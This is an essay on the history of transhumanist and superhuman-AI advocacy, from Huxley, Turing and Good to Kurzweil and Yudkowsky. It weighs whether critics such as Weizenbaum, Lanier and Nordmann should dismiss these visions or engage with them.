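# Dismissing or Taking Seriously the Advocates of Dangerous and Doubtful Technologies: The Case of Superhuman AI

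## Who are the advocates, and what is the dilemma?

Transhumanists want to use technology to take human beings beyond their present biological limits. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) describes transhumanism as both a philosophy and a social movement, with interests ranging from self-tracking and prosthetics to gene editing and the abolition of death. Advocating better prosthetics doesn't harm anyone's reputation, but advocating the more radical technologies can. This is especially true of superhuman AI, a machine that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Many transhumanists expect such a machine and some have tried to build it, while many experts doubted for decades that anyone could.

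Predictions of superhuman AI usually come with two others, the singularity and mind uploading. The singularity is the predicted moment when self-improving machines make further change too fast for people to follow. Mind uploading would copy a person's mind from the brain into a computer. In the usual version, a machine would scan the brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, and software would rebuild the network from the scan. A powerful computer would then run the result, which would have the original person's memories and character.

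In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) reconstructs the reasoning behind the hope of uploading minds: the brain is matter, matter is at bottom a pattern of information, and information can move from one medium to another, so a mind can too. He also reports two objections. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles holds that the argument brings back the old split between mind and body, which materialists are supposed to have given up. The philosopher John Searle holds that more computing power is not the same as consciousness. Searle's objection is a bigger problem for uploading than for superhuman AI, because a copy of a person that lacked consciousness would fail by the customer's own standards, whereas a machine could outdo every human engineer without feeling anything.

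### From Huxley to Yudkowsky

The French engineer Jean Coutrot wrote of *transhumanisme* in 1937, though he meant a union of different humanisms, not a change in human nature. The British biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO and a supporter of eugenics, is usually credited with coining "transhumanism" in 1957, the date Farman gives. Dunér found the word in Huxley's papers, in a private note of 11 February 1951, where Huxley borrows it from a character in a T. S. Eliot play and proposes it as a name for "the religion of the future". Huxley used it publicly that April, in lectures in Washington.

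Julian Huxley's famous essay *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015) discusses education, ugly towns, population growth and the teaching of spiritual experience, but does not mention robots or thinking machines. His formula is "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Later transhumanists would recognise the tone in which he writes that evolution has appointed man its "managing director" and that man cannot refuse the job. His brother Aldous, who wrote *Brave New World*, had distrusted that kind of talk for years. Dunér cites a letter of November 1942 in which Aldous warned Julian that any religion occupied with a better future risked becoming ruthless, since people pursuing a distant goal can behave terribly.

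The idea of superhuman machines came from mathematicians. In 1951, the year of Huxley's note, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them eventually "to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes the passage in a timeline of early arguments about AI. The statistician I. J. Good supplied an argument for Turing's forecast while he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory.

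Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, so long as the machine was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. Quotations often omit this proviso, but Vinge includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that gave the singularity its popular name.

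The argument is hard to fault, but it proves less than people sometimes suppose. It assumes a machine that already surpasses everybody, but defining such a machine gives no reason to think that anyone can build one. It also assumes that each generation of machines will find the next improvement about as easy as the last. If the improvements get harder faster than the machines get better, the explosion peters out. Even so, Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and he thought one would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century.

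Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the idea of clever machines with the wish to escape the body. Harvard University Press published his *Mind Children* (1988), which was translated into six languages. The best-known hostile summary comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had turned against much of his own field. In a conversation recorded by the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen (*The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*), Weizenbaum says that for Moravec the essence of man is information, the body is a mere vehicle, and consciousness can and should move into a robot that does not die. He also quotes Moravec's term for what follows, a "post-biological society".

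Meanwhile an organised movement was forming in the United States, mostly without reference to Huxley. The physics teacher Robert Ettinger had launched cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later technology will revive them. Farman finds the word "transhuman" in Ettinger's 1972 book, with no reference to Julian Huxley near it. Dunér observes that today's transhumanists seldom discuss Huxley at length, although she argues that they inherited his idea that humanity should take over and steer evolution. In California in 1988, Max More and Tom Morrow started the journal *Extropy*, named for the opposite of entropy, and later an institute. Their circle became known as the Extropians, who met at conferences and argued on a mailing list about life extension, nanotechnology, uploading and thinking machines.

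Several people who became important later belonged to that circle or had ties to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998, and later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which has since closed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a much larger public with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, and Google later hired him.

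### Why people reached for the word "crank"

A crank holds a theory with great confidence against the judgement of the relevant experts and does not respond to their objections. Calling someone a crank also implies that nobody is obliged to answer them.

It is easy to see how outsiders arrived at it. Max More had been Max O'Connor. The futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary renamed himself FM-2030 and has lain in cold storage in the care of the cryonics company Alcor since July 2000. Ettinger first published his book on freezing the dead himself, and two of the early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw. Good's deadline came and went with no ultraintelligent machine. Even the most eminent advocates could be alarming in conversation. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that people might count themselves lucky if future robots kept them as pets.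 When the science journalist John Horgan visited him in 1993, a former associate begged Horgan not to exploit Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and proposed a rule: if Minsky will not say it three times, do not print it. (Horgan, in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, tells the story.)

But odd names and wild remarks are not part of the definition, which is hard to apply because it depends on who the relevant experts are. On the prospects of machine intelligence, the obvious candidates are people who work on it, as Minsky and Moravec did. Turing and Good also worked in computing. Moravec ran a laboratory, and only part of his own discipline disagreed with him, whereas the whole of geophysics contradicts a flat-earther.

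Weizenbaum told a parable about dissenters like himself, which Pörksen remembers him calling the curriculum vitae of a counterexample. Somebody presents a fact that the accepted theory cannot accommodate, and before anyone looks at the fact, they ask who this person is, what school he comes from and where he has published. If the answers are bad, they dismiss the counterexample. Moravec would have had good answers to all these questions in 1988. Academics use such questions as a rough filter to avoid reading cranks, and he passed it. Weizenbaum complained about this to Pörksen, saying that such ideas did not count as science fiction in the United States but circulated at its top universities.

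An advocate who passes the filter can still be wrong. A roboticist knows a good deal about what robots can do this year but has no special authority on whether a copied mind would be the same person. Some people on the movement's fringes could also fairly be called cranks. But calling someone a crank is a judgment about how they reason, and it leaves open whether the technology they want can be built and what they and their readers will do in trying to build it.

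### Two costly options

A critic who thinks the advocates are wrong, and possibly dangerous, can dismiss them or engage with them. Dismissing them has no immediate downside. But if the movement turns out to do harm, it will by then have recruited members, raised money and gained allies in government with little informed opposition, because people who knew enough to object thought it beneath them.

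Engaging with the advocates also has immediate drawbacks. A professor who publishes a careful refutation of mind uploading implies that the subject deserves academic attention, and its supporters can then say there is a debate about it. If the technology is a fantasy, the refutation has made it seem more credible. Writing the refutation also takes time that the professor could have spent on what computers already do to people at work or in court.

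Weizenbaum addressed the dilemma by asking separately whether superhuman machines will come and what effects the belief in them has in the meantime.

The first is feasibility. A technology is feasible if people can build it in a relevant time, which is a stronger condition than being physically possible. Weizenbaum did not call superhuman machines impossible. He told Pörksen that they would take many generations to build, if they could be built at all. For anyone deciding what to do about them at the time, that was nearly the same as being impossible.

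Harm from success occurs only if the promised technology works. Turing's machines that take control are the standard case. Harm from pursuit is done by people acting on the vision, whether or not the technology ever works. Aldous Huxley's worry about his brother's new religion was of this kind. He could fear what people might do in pursuit of the better future without knowing whether it would arrive.

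A worthless medicine shows the difference. Suppose a man sells a herb as a cure for diabetes, and a chemist finds it inert. The chemist has established that the cure is not feasible and that the herb itself will harm no one. But a patient who throws away her insulin to take it still dies, whether the seller was a swindler or believed every word. A chemist who considered only the herb's own effects would miss this danger.

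So if somebody proved that superhuman AI cannot be built, that would rule out harm from success but not harm from pursuit. It does not follow that pursuit has caused any harm. Plenty of people believe in improbable technologies and hurt nobody; most of Ettinger's readers never even signed up to be frozen. Whether believers in superhuman AI have done damage is a factual question, and the example of the herb shows only that doubts about feasibility cannot settle it.

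The advocates want different things, which makes the choice harder. Kurzweil looks forward to superhuman AI and expects human and machine intelligence to spread together through the universe until its matter becomes intelligent. Yudkowsky at first wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible, turned in the early 2000s to the problem of building superhuman AI safely, and now wants development stopped because he expects such an AI to kill everyone. Moravec represents succession, the view that machines should replace humanity, or that it would be acceptable if they did. Bostrom is harder to place. He has done as much as anyone to make the danger of superhuman AI a respectable topic, but Farman points out that his 2002 list of existential risks includes a future in which humans survive but never become posthuman.

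Some critics group these views together. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies that they see as driving the race to build general AI, including transhumanism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a leading moral priority). The ideologies do share origins, as the Extropian mailing list shows, but those origins are a poor guide to what each would have a government do. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both think superhuman AI is feasible, unlike most of the people who have called either of them a crank, but Yudkowsky wants to outlaw the machine that Kurzweil is waiting for.

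## Can a vision be dangerous if its machines are never built?

Most warnings about superhuman machines assume that the machines will work. The best-known warning of this kind came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. His April 2000 *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) threatened to make human beings an endangered species. Joy traced his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he ran into Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference.

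Joy broadly accepted Kurzweil's forecasts but feared the future Kurzweil looked forward to. In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) picks out two scenarios from Joy's essay. In one, robots learn to manufacture, copy and improve themselves, then clear humanity away as people clear a forest to build on the land. In the other, people stay in charge, and one of them uses cheap computing power to design a disease that kills only people of one race. Harvey Blume, writing in The American Prospect, mentions another of Joy's fears, that tiny self-copying machines would spread like lethal viruses.

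Joy called for a public debate and, according to Dixon in *Manifest Technology*, raised the possibility of researchers voluntarily giving up some lines of work. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a philosopher's reply, called this unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring people who had thought about these technologies for longer. Anyone who considered the technologies impossible could reply more simply that machines unable to copy themselves could not overrun people. The engineered disease Joy feared requires less than the robots do, but it still depends on biology and computing advancing as he expected. All these harms would occur only if the technologies worked, so his case is only as strong as the forecasts he borrowed.

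In 2004, *Foreign Policy* asked several writers to name the world's most dangerous idea, and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism. He was thinking more of biotechnology than of robots, and he feared mainly for political equality. On his account, people have equal rights because they share a human nature that matters more than their differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. If some people turn themselves into something superior, they may claim superior rights, and those who cannot afford the treatment will be left behind. Fukuyama thought it would be a mistake, though a tempting one, to dismiss transhumanists as a cult that took science fiction too seriously, because ordinary medicine was already moving towards their goals with drugs that change mood and behaviour.

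His fear requires some working technology, though much less than Joy's. An enhancement that does nothing gives the rich man who paid for it no better claim to special rights, though he may well believe it does.

### Weizenbaum's two answers

Weizenbaum worried about what visions of superhuman AI would lead people to think. In an interview first published in German in 2000, Pörksen told him that much of what Minsky and Moravec predicted seemed absurd, though some of it was entertaining, and asked whether anyone had to take it seriously.

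Weizenbaum divided this into two questions. The first was whether to expect superior robots and fear becoming their pets. He said no, and added that debating technical feasibility with the advocates of such machines was "a losing game" that only spurred new and perhaps equally undesirable developments. The second was whether to take the ideas themselves seriously. He said yes, absolutely, because these advocates were spreading "an extremely dangerous image of man".

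He doesn't explain why the game is a losing one, but another exchange suggests a reason. Pörksen wondered whether AI's failures might give people new confidence by showing them what machines couldn't do. Weizenbaum called this nonsense. Human dignity should not depend on how well a computer plays chess, and anyone who defends it that way is still judging people by comparison with machines. A critic who lists things computers can't do also gives engineers a list of things to try next, and has to give up part of the argument whenever they succeed.

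Weizenbaum wanted a defence that no invention could undermine. He said that every person is the result of an individual history in a particular society, so a machine with a different history would not be a human being, even if it looked and moved like one. This is true, but Moravec could accept it, because he wanted the robots to be different from human beings. The difference alone does not show that they would be a bad replacement.

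Weizenbaum had separated technical power from people's attitudes long before this interview. In 1983 he reviewed *The Fifth Generation* for The New York Review of Books. The book, by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck, was about a Japanese plan to build intelligent computers. The plan's director promised, among other things, that the machines would eliminate "distortions in values". Weizenbaum expected readers to ask whether computers had the technical power to do this, but he thought they should ask how willing people were to surrender their own judgment for convenience.

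One of the book's proposals was a robot that would listen to old people's stories over and over and say it enjoyed them. Weizenbaum objected that the robot would be lying. Even without being intelligent, it would do harm in this way if a lonely owner accepted it and relatives took its presence as permission to stay away.

### From "meat machine" to the end of humanity

In the conversation with Pörksen, Weizenbaum describes the view that man is a machine that scientists can in principle decode, and will soon be able to correct and improve, because every aspect of life is computable. He argues that people who accept this view lose their reverence for human beings, and then come to find both the possible end of humanity and cruelty in the meantime bearable.

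Weizenbaum's main example of the description is Minsky's remark that the brain is merely a meat machine. He points out that English distinguishes living flesh from dead meat, which one can fry or burn, while German has only *Fleisch* for both.

Pörksen objected that people have always borrowed metaphors from machinery, as when they call the heart a pump or say that someone has a screw loose. Weizenbaum replied that this habit was only about three hundred years old, but he granted that all understanding works by comparison and that science needs simplified models of human beings as processors of information. He objected to the words "nothing more than" and said he would like to delete such phrases from every scientific text.

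He gave the example of two men who each feel a hand on their shoulder. One is a young man sitting miserably in a library after quarrelling with his girlfriend, and the other is a wanted criminal sitting in a station waiting room. A description of the pressure on the skin could be the same for both, but it would leave out everything that mattered to either man.

The most notorious part of the argument is the comparison with National Socialism. Weizenbaum had said of *Mind Children* that Moravec was ultimately aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity". When Pörksen said he did not see the purpose of the analogy, Weizenbaum first replied that people are shaped by their history, and that it was no surprise that he of all people, "a German Jew", should think of this comparison where someone else would notice something different.

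Pressed again, he said that Moravec did not practise the Hitler salute in front of the mirror, but that this was not the point. The Nazis had portrayed Jews as vermin, and the metaphor had legitimised mass murder. He thought Nazism and Moravec's ideas shared the degradation of human beings and the fantasy of a perfect new man who had to be created at all costs. In Moravec's version, human beings have disappeared by the time this work is finished.

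Weizenbaum had also used the comparison in his 1983 review. He took a passage in which Feigenbaum and McCorduck warned intellectuals that they would end up in a museum if they ignored the computer, replaced the word "computer" with a blank, and asked readers to imagine Goebbels speaking the lines. That comparison was about bullying people into joining a revolution, a much less serious charge than the later one about denying that people are fully human.

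Pörksen continued to defend Minsky and Moravec, saying that nobody is helpless before an image of man, since people feel and act as individuals. Weizenbaum answered by pointing to the crowds that had shouted "Sieg Heil". Pörksen then suggested that the two researchers were only dreaming an old dream, like the rabbi of Prague who, in legend, made a golem out of clay. Weizenbaum replied that the dream's age proved its power but did not prove it harmless, and that people now believed science could make it come true.

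Finally, Pörksen brought up researchers who built networks of artificial neurons and let intelligence emerge from them, which seemed a humbler approach. Weizenbaum did not believe they were humble. He said AI researchers had admitted earlier mistakes and then presented the admission as huge progress.

The weakest step in his argument is from describing people as machines to losing respect for them. Someone who calls people vermin is already recommending getting rid of them, because that is what people do with vermin, but someone who calls them machines isn't recommending anything in particular. People maintain machines, insure them and sometimes grow fond of them. At the end of the conversation, Weizenbaum himself approves of a writer's advice to be kind to machines, since those who treat machines well may come to treat each other better.

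The metaphors also cover different people. Nazi propaganda called Jews vermin to set them apart from everyone else, whereas Minsky's meat machines include Minsky. A description that applies to everyone gives no reason to single out victims. It might still lower respect for everyone, as Weizenbaum feared, but the Nazi case is not evidence of that. The cheering crowd is also not good evidence of what a metaphor can do by itself, since the Nazis had a party, a police force and a government as well.

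Some people who hold the belief draw the opposite conclusion from it. Blume quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says that robots might one day be conscious because human beings are conscious and are themselves a sort of robot. Dennett puts people and machines in the same class, as Minsky did, but this leads him to think better of some possible machines without thinking worse of people.

Weizenbaum's last step is better supported, because Moravec did look forward to a world inherited by robots. But he didn't have to despise anyone to find the end of humanity bearable. If a person is essentially information, and that information can move into a robot, nothing essential is lost when the last human body dies. Moravec thought of the robots as his children, and today's advocates of succession can reason the same way.

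The belief that the end of humanity would be no great loss is alarming, but it won't end humanity unless somebody also has the means, and the means Weizenbaum was discussing were machines he did not expect to be built. Without them, the harm would be cruelty or neglect towards people alive now. He connects the belief to that harm only through the loss of respect, the part of his argument with the least evidence. In 2000 Lanier proposed another way the belief could lead to present harm, and Dale Carrico and Richard Jones later looked for more.

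### Lanier's half a manifesto

Lanier was an insider. He had coined the term "virtual reality" and founded the first company that tried to sell it. At the time he wrote the manifesto, he was lead scientist of a project to let people in different places meet in a shared simulation over the internet. He published it on Edge, a website where well-known scientists and technologists argue with each other, and many of the people it attacked were his friends. He called it half a manifesto because the other half would have praised the computer culture he liked.

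Lanier gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to six beliefs, which come to roughly this:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are such patterns and nothing more.
3. Subjective experience is unreal or unimportant.
4. Something like Darwinian evolution is the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law, by which computing power at a given price doubles every year and a half or so, will make information systems better as well as faster.
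6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will soon transform life on Earth, perhaps in about 2020.

Lanier's complaint about the first two is close to Weizenbaum's about "nothing more than". Lanier did not object to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, or to comparing minds with computers, but he thought that people who allowed no other comparison had moved from science to dogmatic religion.

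He also thought the sixth belief was false, because its holders confused the ideal computers of theory with the ones people know how to build. Real software is brittle. Ten years earlier, a program on his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files. His new laptop was faster in every respect but had to run overnight to do the same job, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. He joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity if superintelligent robots ever set out to consume it.

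Lanier, like Weizenbaum, did not expect the machines to be built. Before computers can design their own successors, someone has to write the first program capable of it, and Lanier saw no evidence that people could. He thought believers avoided this difficulty by hoping that computers would somehow become smart on their own. His primary objection, as he called it, concerned the software people were already using. People who expect computers to become smart on their own can tolerate a lot of bad software while they wait.

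Lanier made the point with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the judge cannot tell, people usually conclude that the machine has become more like a person, but Lanier observed that the person may have become more like a machine. Americans behave stupidly to make a simple program look smart when they borrow money they do not need because credit-rating programs reward them for it. Lenders had kept trusting the ratings even when personal bankruptcies became widespread in prosperous times.

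Lanier agreed with his opponents that technology would bring huge and sudden changes, but he held that particular people would be responsible for whatever happened. "There is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility," he wrote. Suppose a bank clerk tells a customer that the computer has refused her loan. Somebody wrote the program, somebody at the bank bought it, and somebody could have overruled it. If they all talk as though the computer decided on its own, the customer has nobody to complain to.

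His largest fear was that cybernetic totalism might catch on as widely as the ideas of Freud or Marx, or more widely, because its believers were building the software that would run society. It could then cause suffering for millions. Marxists had to persuade or coerce people, but a programmer's assumptions can affect people who have never heard of them, through a form they have to fill in or a rating they cannot escape.

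Lanier's account of harm from pursuit is better than Weizenbaum's because Lanier explains how one person's belief comes to hurt another. He is less convincing about how much of the harm the belief causes. He gives other reasons for bad software: old code accumulates, different programs do not fit together, and programmers under pressure to release new versions have no time to plan. Lenders can like a cheap program that sorts their applicants without having any view about the future of intelligence. Lanier says that believers in AI are more likely to tolerate bad software, which may be so, but he doesn't compare them with anyone else.

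The American Prospect's Blume noticed another gap. Irritating software does not justify a comparison with history's worst ideologies, and Lanier's direst warnings depend on the use of computers in human genetic engineering. Lanier expected mediocre software to keep such engineering expensive. The very rich might then buy something close to immortality while everyone else still died, until the two groups were hardly the same species. Fukuyama soon had much the same worry. But this harm occurs only if the treatments work for those who can pay, so the manifesto's case that a vision can be dangerous without its machines rests on its more modest examples.

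### What the critics said

Dennett, whom Lanier had named as a cybernetic totalist, was among those who replied on Edge. In *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, McCarty (2000) forwarded part of Dennett's reply to an email list for humanities scholars. Dennett asked whether the totalists were supposed to be hopelessly wrong, or cheerleaders nobody should follow because they might succeed. He had found the same tension in Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

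He then offered the best way to resolve the apparent contradiction. The totalists may be wrong about what they can build, and people who take them seriously may end up creating something else that is evil. Both can be true, just as an inert herb can kill a diabetic who takes it instead of treatment. But a critic who argues this has to show where the harm comes from.

Dennett also warned Lanier about his future admirers. He said that Weizenbaum had offered reasoned criticisms and soon became the darling of intellectuals who understood almost nothing about the technology and merely wanted a voice on their side. Any critic who speaks out runs this risk and can't entirely control it. Dennett was ruder elsewhere in the reply. Du Pasquier (2002), in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, quotes him as telling Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism", and also reports that he dismissed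 the hope of physical immortality soon through cell repair as a foolish fantasy. Lanier had wondered in the manifesto whether thinkers such as Dennett accepted the sixth belief as well as the others. Dennett evidently rejected at least one of the hopes that went with it, which suggests that the six beliefs are less closely connected than the word "totalism" implies.

Others disputed the argument about software. The historian George Dyson, whom McCarty also quotes, recalled that the mathematician John von Neumann had studied how to build reliable organisms from unreliable parts. In Dyson's view, sloppy code was bringing the digital world to life, much as a messy chemical soup had produced living things. If he was right, the sloppy code that Lanier emphasised as an obstacle to superhuman machines was likely to help produce them.

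In a comment on the Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*, an extropian editor objected to how Lanier portrayed the believers. He recalled Lanier telling him years earlier that his extropianism was "contaminated by compassion and humility", and complained that Lanier still seemed to think posthumanists must hate humanity. This is a fair complaint about some of the manifesto's tone, but it does not answer the argument about responsibility, since a kind programmer can also write a program that nobody takes responsibility for.

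Kurzweil (2001) gave the longest reply, in *One Half of an Argument*. He attributed "engineer's pessimism" to Lanier, meaning the tendency of people who struggle with today's problems to miss the longer trend. In 1985, he wrote, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome could not believe that anyone would finish the whole genome in fifteen years. Lanier (2000) had already challenged this style of reasoning in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asking whether such trends predict anything or merely connect arbitrarily chosen dots.

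Kurzweil denied that software was standing still. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled roughly every year. In 1985 a speech recognition package cost $5,000 and recognised 1,000 words; by 2001 a $50 package recognised 100,000. He added that the software that landed aircraft hardly ever failed. He also argued that programmers could copy the methods of the human brain rather than invent intelligence from nothing, and he expected scientists to have modelled the brain in detail within thirty years.

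Kurzweil also corrected Lanier's dates. He expected affordable hardware to match the brain by 2020, the software around 2030, and the singularity perhaps in 2040 or 2050.

Nearly all of this concerns feasibility. Lanier had invited this focus by arguing at length that software was too bad for the machines to be built, and the result was the kind of debate Weizenbaum had advised against. Kurzweil never addresses Lanier's point about credit ratings. He answers the fear about the rich by saying that these technologies soon become almost free, and the fear that millions might suffer by saying that it does not follow from Lanier's half of an argument. He is right that this last claim, the manifesto's largest, does not follow, because Lanier had shown how such suffering could come about but not that it was likely.

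Kurzweil agrees with Lanier that our destiny is in our hands, but he counts our technology as part of "our hands". This weakens his agreement about responsibility a good deal. If a bank's program counts as one of those hands, a customer who wants to know who refused her loan still has no answer.

### Lanier after the manifesto

Ten years later Lanier returned to the subject in his book *You Are Not a Gadget*. The Fortnightly Review's *The Wonders of Man in the Age of Simulations* (2010) described the book as a protest against old friends whom he accused of preferring the crowd to the individual and the network to the people in it. An extract published by Powell's, *an apocalypse of self-abdication*, keeps the term "cybernetic totalism" and calls the singularity an apocalyptic idea that Minsky used to describe over dinner in the early 1980s. The forum post *It’s like poetry, they rhyme* quotes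 a passage in which Lanier names Weizenbaum among the better-known figures in a humanistic tradition of computer science.

Lanier's case changed more in 2014, after Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned publicly that AI might destroy humanity. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that AI would probably be less of a threat as a real thing than as a fake one, by which he meant the story that engineers are creating a new form of life that will surpass people. In his view, those who welcomed the machines and those who dreaded them were both telling this story. In 2000 he had treated Joy's fear as a rival to his own, but by 2014 he thought such fears were part of the problem.

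His argument no longer depended on software being bad. Automatic translation had become useful, and he was glad of it. For decades, researchers had tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate using a pair of dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded by matching new sentences against an enormous stock of existing human translations. Because slang and current events change, translation services need new examples every day, which they collect from millions of translators without asking or paying them.

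A company that presents a translation system as a mind in its own right hides the translators the system cannot do without. Their earnings fall as though their trade had become obsolete. Lanier compared this to a religion in which people labour for a god and a priesthood collects the benefit. The translators are told they are helping the AI, but the money goes to whoever owns the computers.

This example is stronger than the credit ratings because it shows who loses, who gains, and how the myth contributes by making the unpaid work hard to see. But a company would have an obvious motive for not paying translators even if nobody had ever imagined artificial minds. The myth probably makes the arrangement easier to defend, but Lanier does not show that it does more.

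Lanier also imagined a cheap assassination drone that anyone could print at home. Teenagers, terrorists or an AI program might send out swarms of them. He thought it made little difference who or what sent them, because the harm comes from the drones, and talk of autonomous AI lets people avoid the political problem of controlling them. This is sensible if the program is no cleverer than the teenagers, but the difference would matter a great deal if the program could outwit the people trying to stop it. This part of his case, unlike the part about translators, therefore depends on his doubts about whether superhuman AI is feasible.

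The titles of Jaron Lanier's later articles suggest that he has kept to his main argument. His website lists "AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology" (2020), "There is no A.I." (2023) and "The dangerous fantasies driving the quest for super-intelligent AI" (*Nature*, April 2025). Titles are thin evidence, since editors often choose them, but the last one places the danger in the fantasies, as Lanier had done twenty-five years earlier.

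### An image of man, or people who build things

The dangers Weizenbaum and Lanier describe depend on different people holding the belief. For Weizenbaum, the image of man as a machine has to spread through a society until ordinary people think less of each other. For Lanier, it is enough that the people who make and sell the software believe it. Pörksen's objection that individuals can refuse an image of man is therefore serious against Weizenbaum but hardly affects Lanier, because a program will rate a borrower whether or not she accepts its makers' image of man.

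The two accounts also need different evidence. Supporting Weizenbaum's would require showing that people who regard human beings as machines treat them worse than other people do. Supporting Lanier's would require showing that the makers' beliefs affected the design of particular systems, or who got paid. This is easier to investigate, and the results could lead to a specific remedy, such as paying the translators. Weizenbaum's remedy was to defend a humane image of man, which is worth doing in any case but gives legislators little guidance.

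Weizenbaum had once made an argument more like Lanier's, however. In the 1983 review in The New York Review of Books, he noted that the Pentagon's research agency had spent about $500 million on computer research. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted an American programme on the scale of the moon landing, and insisted that there were compelling reasons for it besides defence. Weizenbaum found none in the forty pages that followed. He told students considering the AI laboratories at MIT or Stanford that their work would very probably end up in weapons, whatever the project was called. Even if the laboratories never produced a thinking machine, their research could be used to make missiles more accurate.

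## What is the case for ignoring them?

Weizenbaum and Lanier both thought people should argue against the visions they disliked. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks many such arguments are a mistake, because a critic who writes at length against a far-fetched future helps make it credible. He was writing about nanotechnology, whose promoters had philosophers debating immortality, thought-reading machines and universal abundance. But he meant the criticism to cover any field where people debate the ethics of technologies that don't exist, and one of his examples is machine intelligence.

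### How "if" turns into "then"

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a kind of sentence that begins with a technology somebody might conceivably build and ends with a problem people must deal with now. For example, if molecular manufacturing arrives within fifty years, we need to prepare for an age of global abundance. Or if machines come to act for themselves, we need to change the criminal law so that courts can hold them responsible. The "if" half sounds modest and nobody objects to it, but by the end of the sentence the speaker treats the technology as though it were on its way, without giving any further reason to expect it. Nordmann calls ethical debate of this kind speculative ethics.

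His clearest example concerns immortality. He calls it perfectly legitimate to say that if doctors could stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But it is then easy to conclude that anyone who objects to the research is also withholding the treatment, and then that anyone who doubts the research can succeed soon enough to matter is complicit in murder.

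The accusation differs from the original question in two ways. The question was about a doctor with a working treatment, but the accusation falls on someone with no treatment to withhold. The offence has also shrunk, from refusing to help a dying patient to holding an opinion about biology. This second change is worse, because the doubter disputes whether a treatment is possible. If it is wicked to doubt, nobody may check whether the research has any chance, and everyone has to support it however small the chance is.

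Nordmann quotes nobody who says all this explicitly. The closest quotation is from Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who sees no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. Someone could believe that and still care a lot about whether the research will work. So it is fairer to read the example as showing what the reasoning implies than as reporting what transhumanists think.

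People often extrapolate from past progress to argue that a speculative technology is coming. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. According to the minutes, patients could transmit two bits a minute in 2002 and forty in 2006, and at a similar rate of progress they might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Two measurements are weak evidence for that forecast, though it was not absurd. Nordmann also points out that picking letters by concentrating differs from transmitting a thought, so even a reliable forecast of one would not be a forecast of the other.

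He contrasts this with the response to global warming. People first tried to establish whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, rather than asking philosophers to work out an ethics for life in a flooded Netherlands.

### The opponents' share of the blame

Nordmann faults the opponents of these visions as much as the proponents. Someone who rejects enhanced humans with moral outrage still treats them as a real prospect, and Nordmann calls such debates "future friendly" whichever side wins. He mentions Fukuyama among those who defend a fixed human nature against the advocates of enhancement. Joy fits the description even better, since he took his forecasts from Kurzweil and differed only in finding them alarming.

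Nordmann directs his complaint "with equal force" at critics who accept a burden of proof he thinks isn't theirs and write long arguments against enhancement. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested that much of the opposition to enhancing intelligence might come from an irrational preference for the way things are. To test this, they would ask opponents whether they also object to people becoming less intelligent. Somebody who objects to both changes, they argued, seems to believe that human intelligence is already at exactly the right level, and ought to explain why. Nordmann replies that a person who warns about global warming has to produce evidence, whereas here the person who declines to prepare for an unknowable future has to justify himself.

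I think most readers would agree with him about who should produce evidence that a technology is coming. But Bostrom and Ord's test is about whether enhancement would be good, not whether it is feasible. A sceptic can pass it by saying that cleverer people would be welcome but that he doesn't expect any.

### Are the questions worth anybody's time?

Nordmann argues that speculative ethics relies on credulous reasoning, wastes scarce ethical concern, and raises unintelligible questions.

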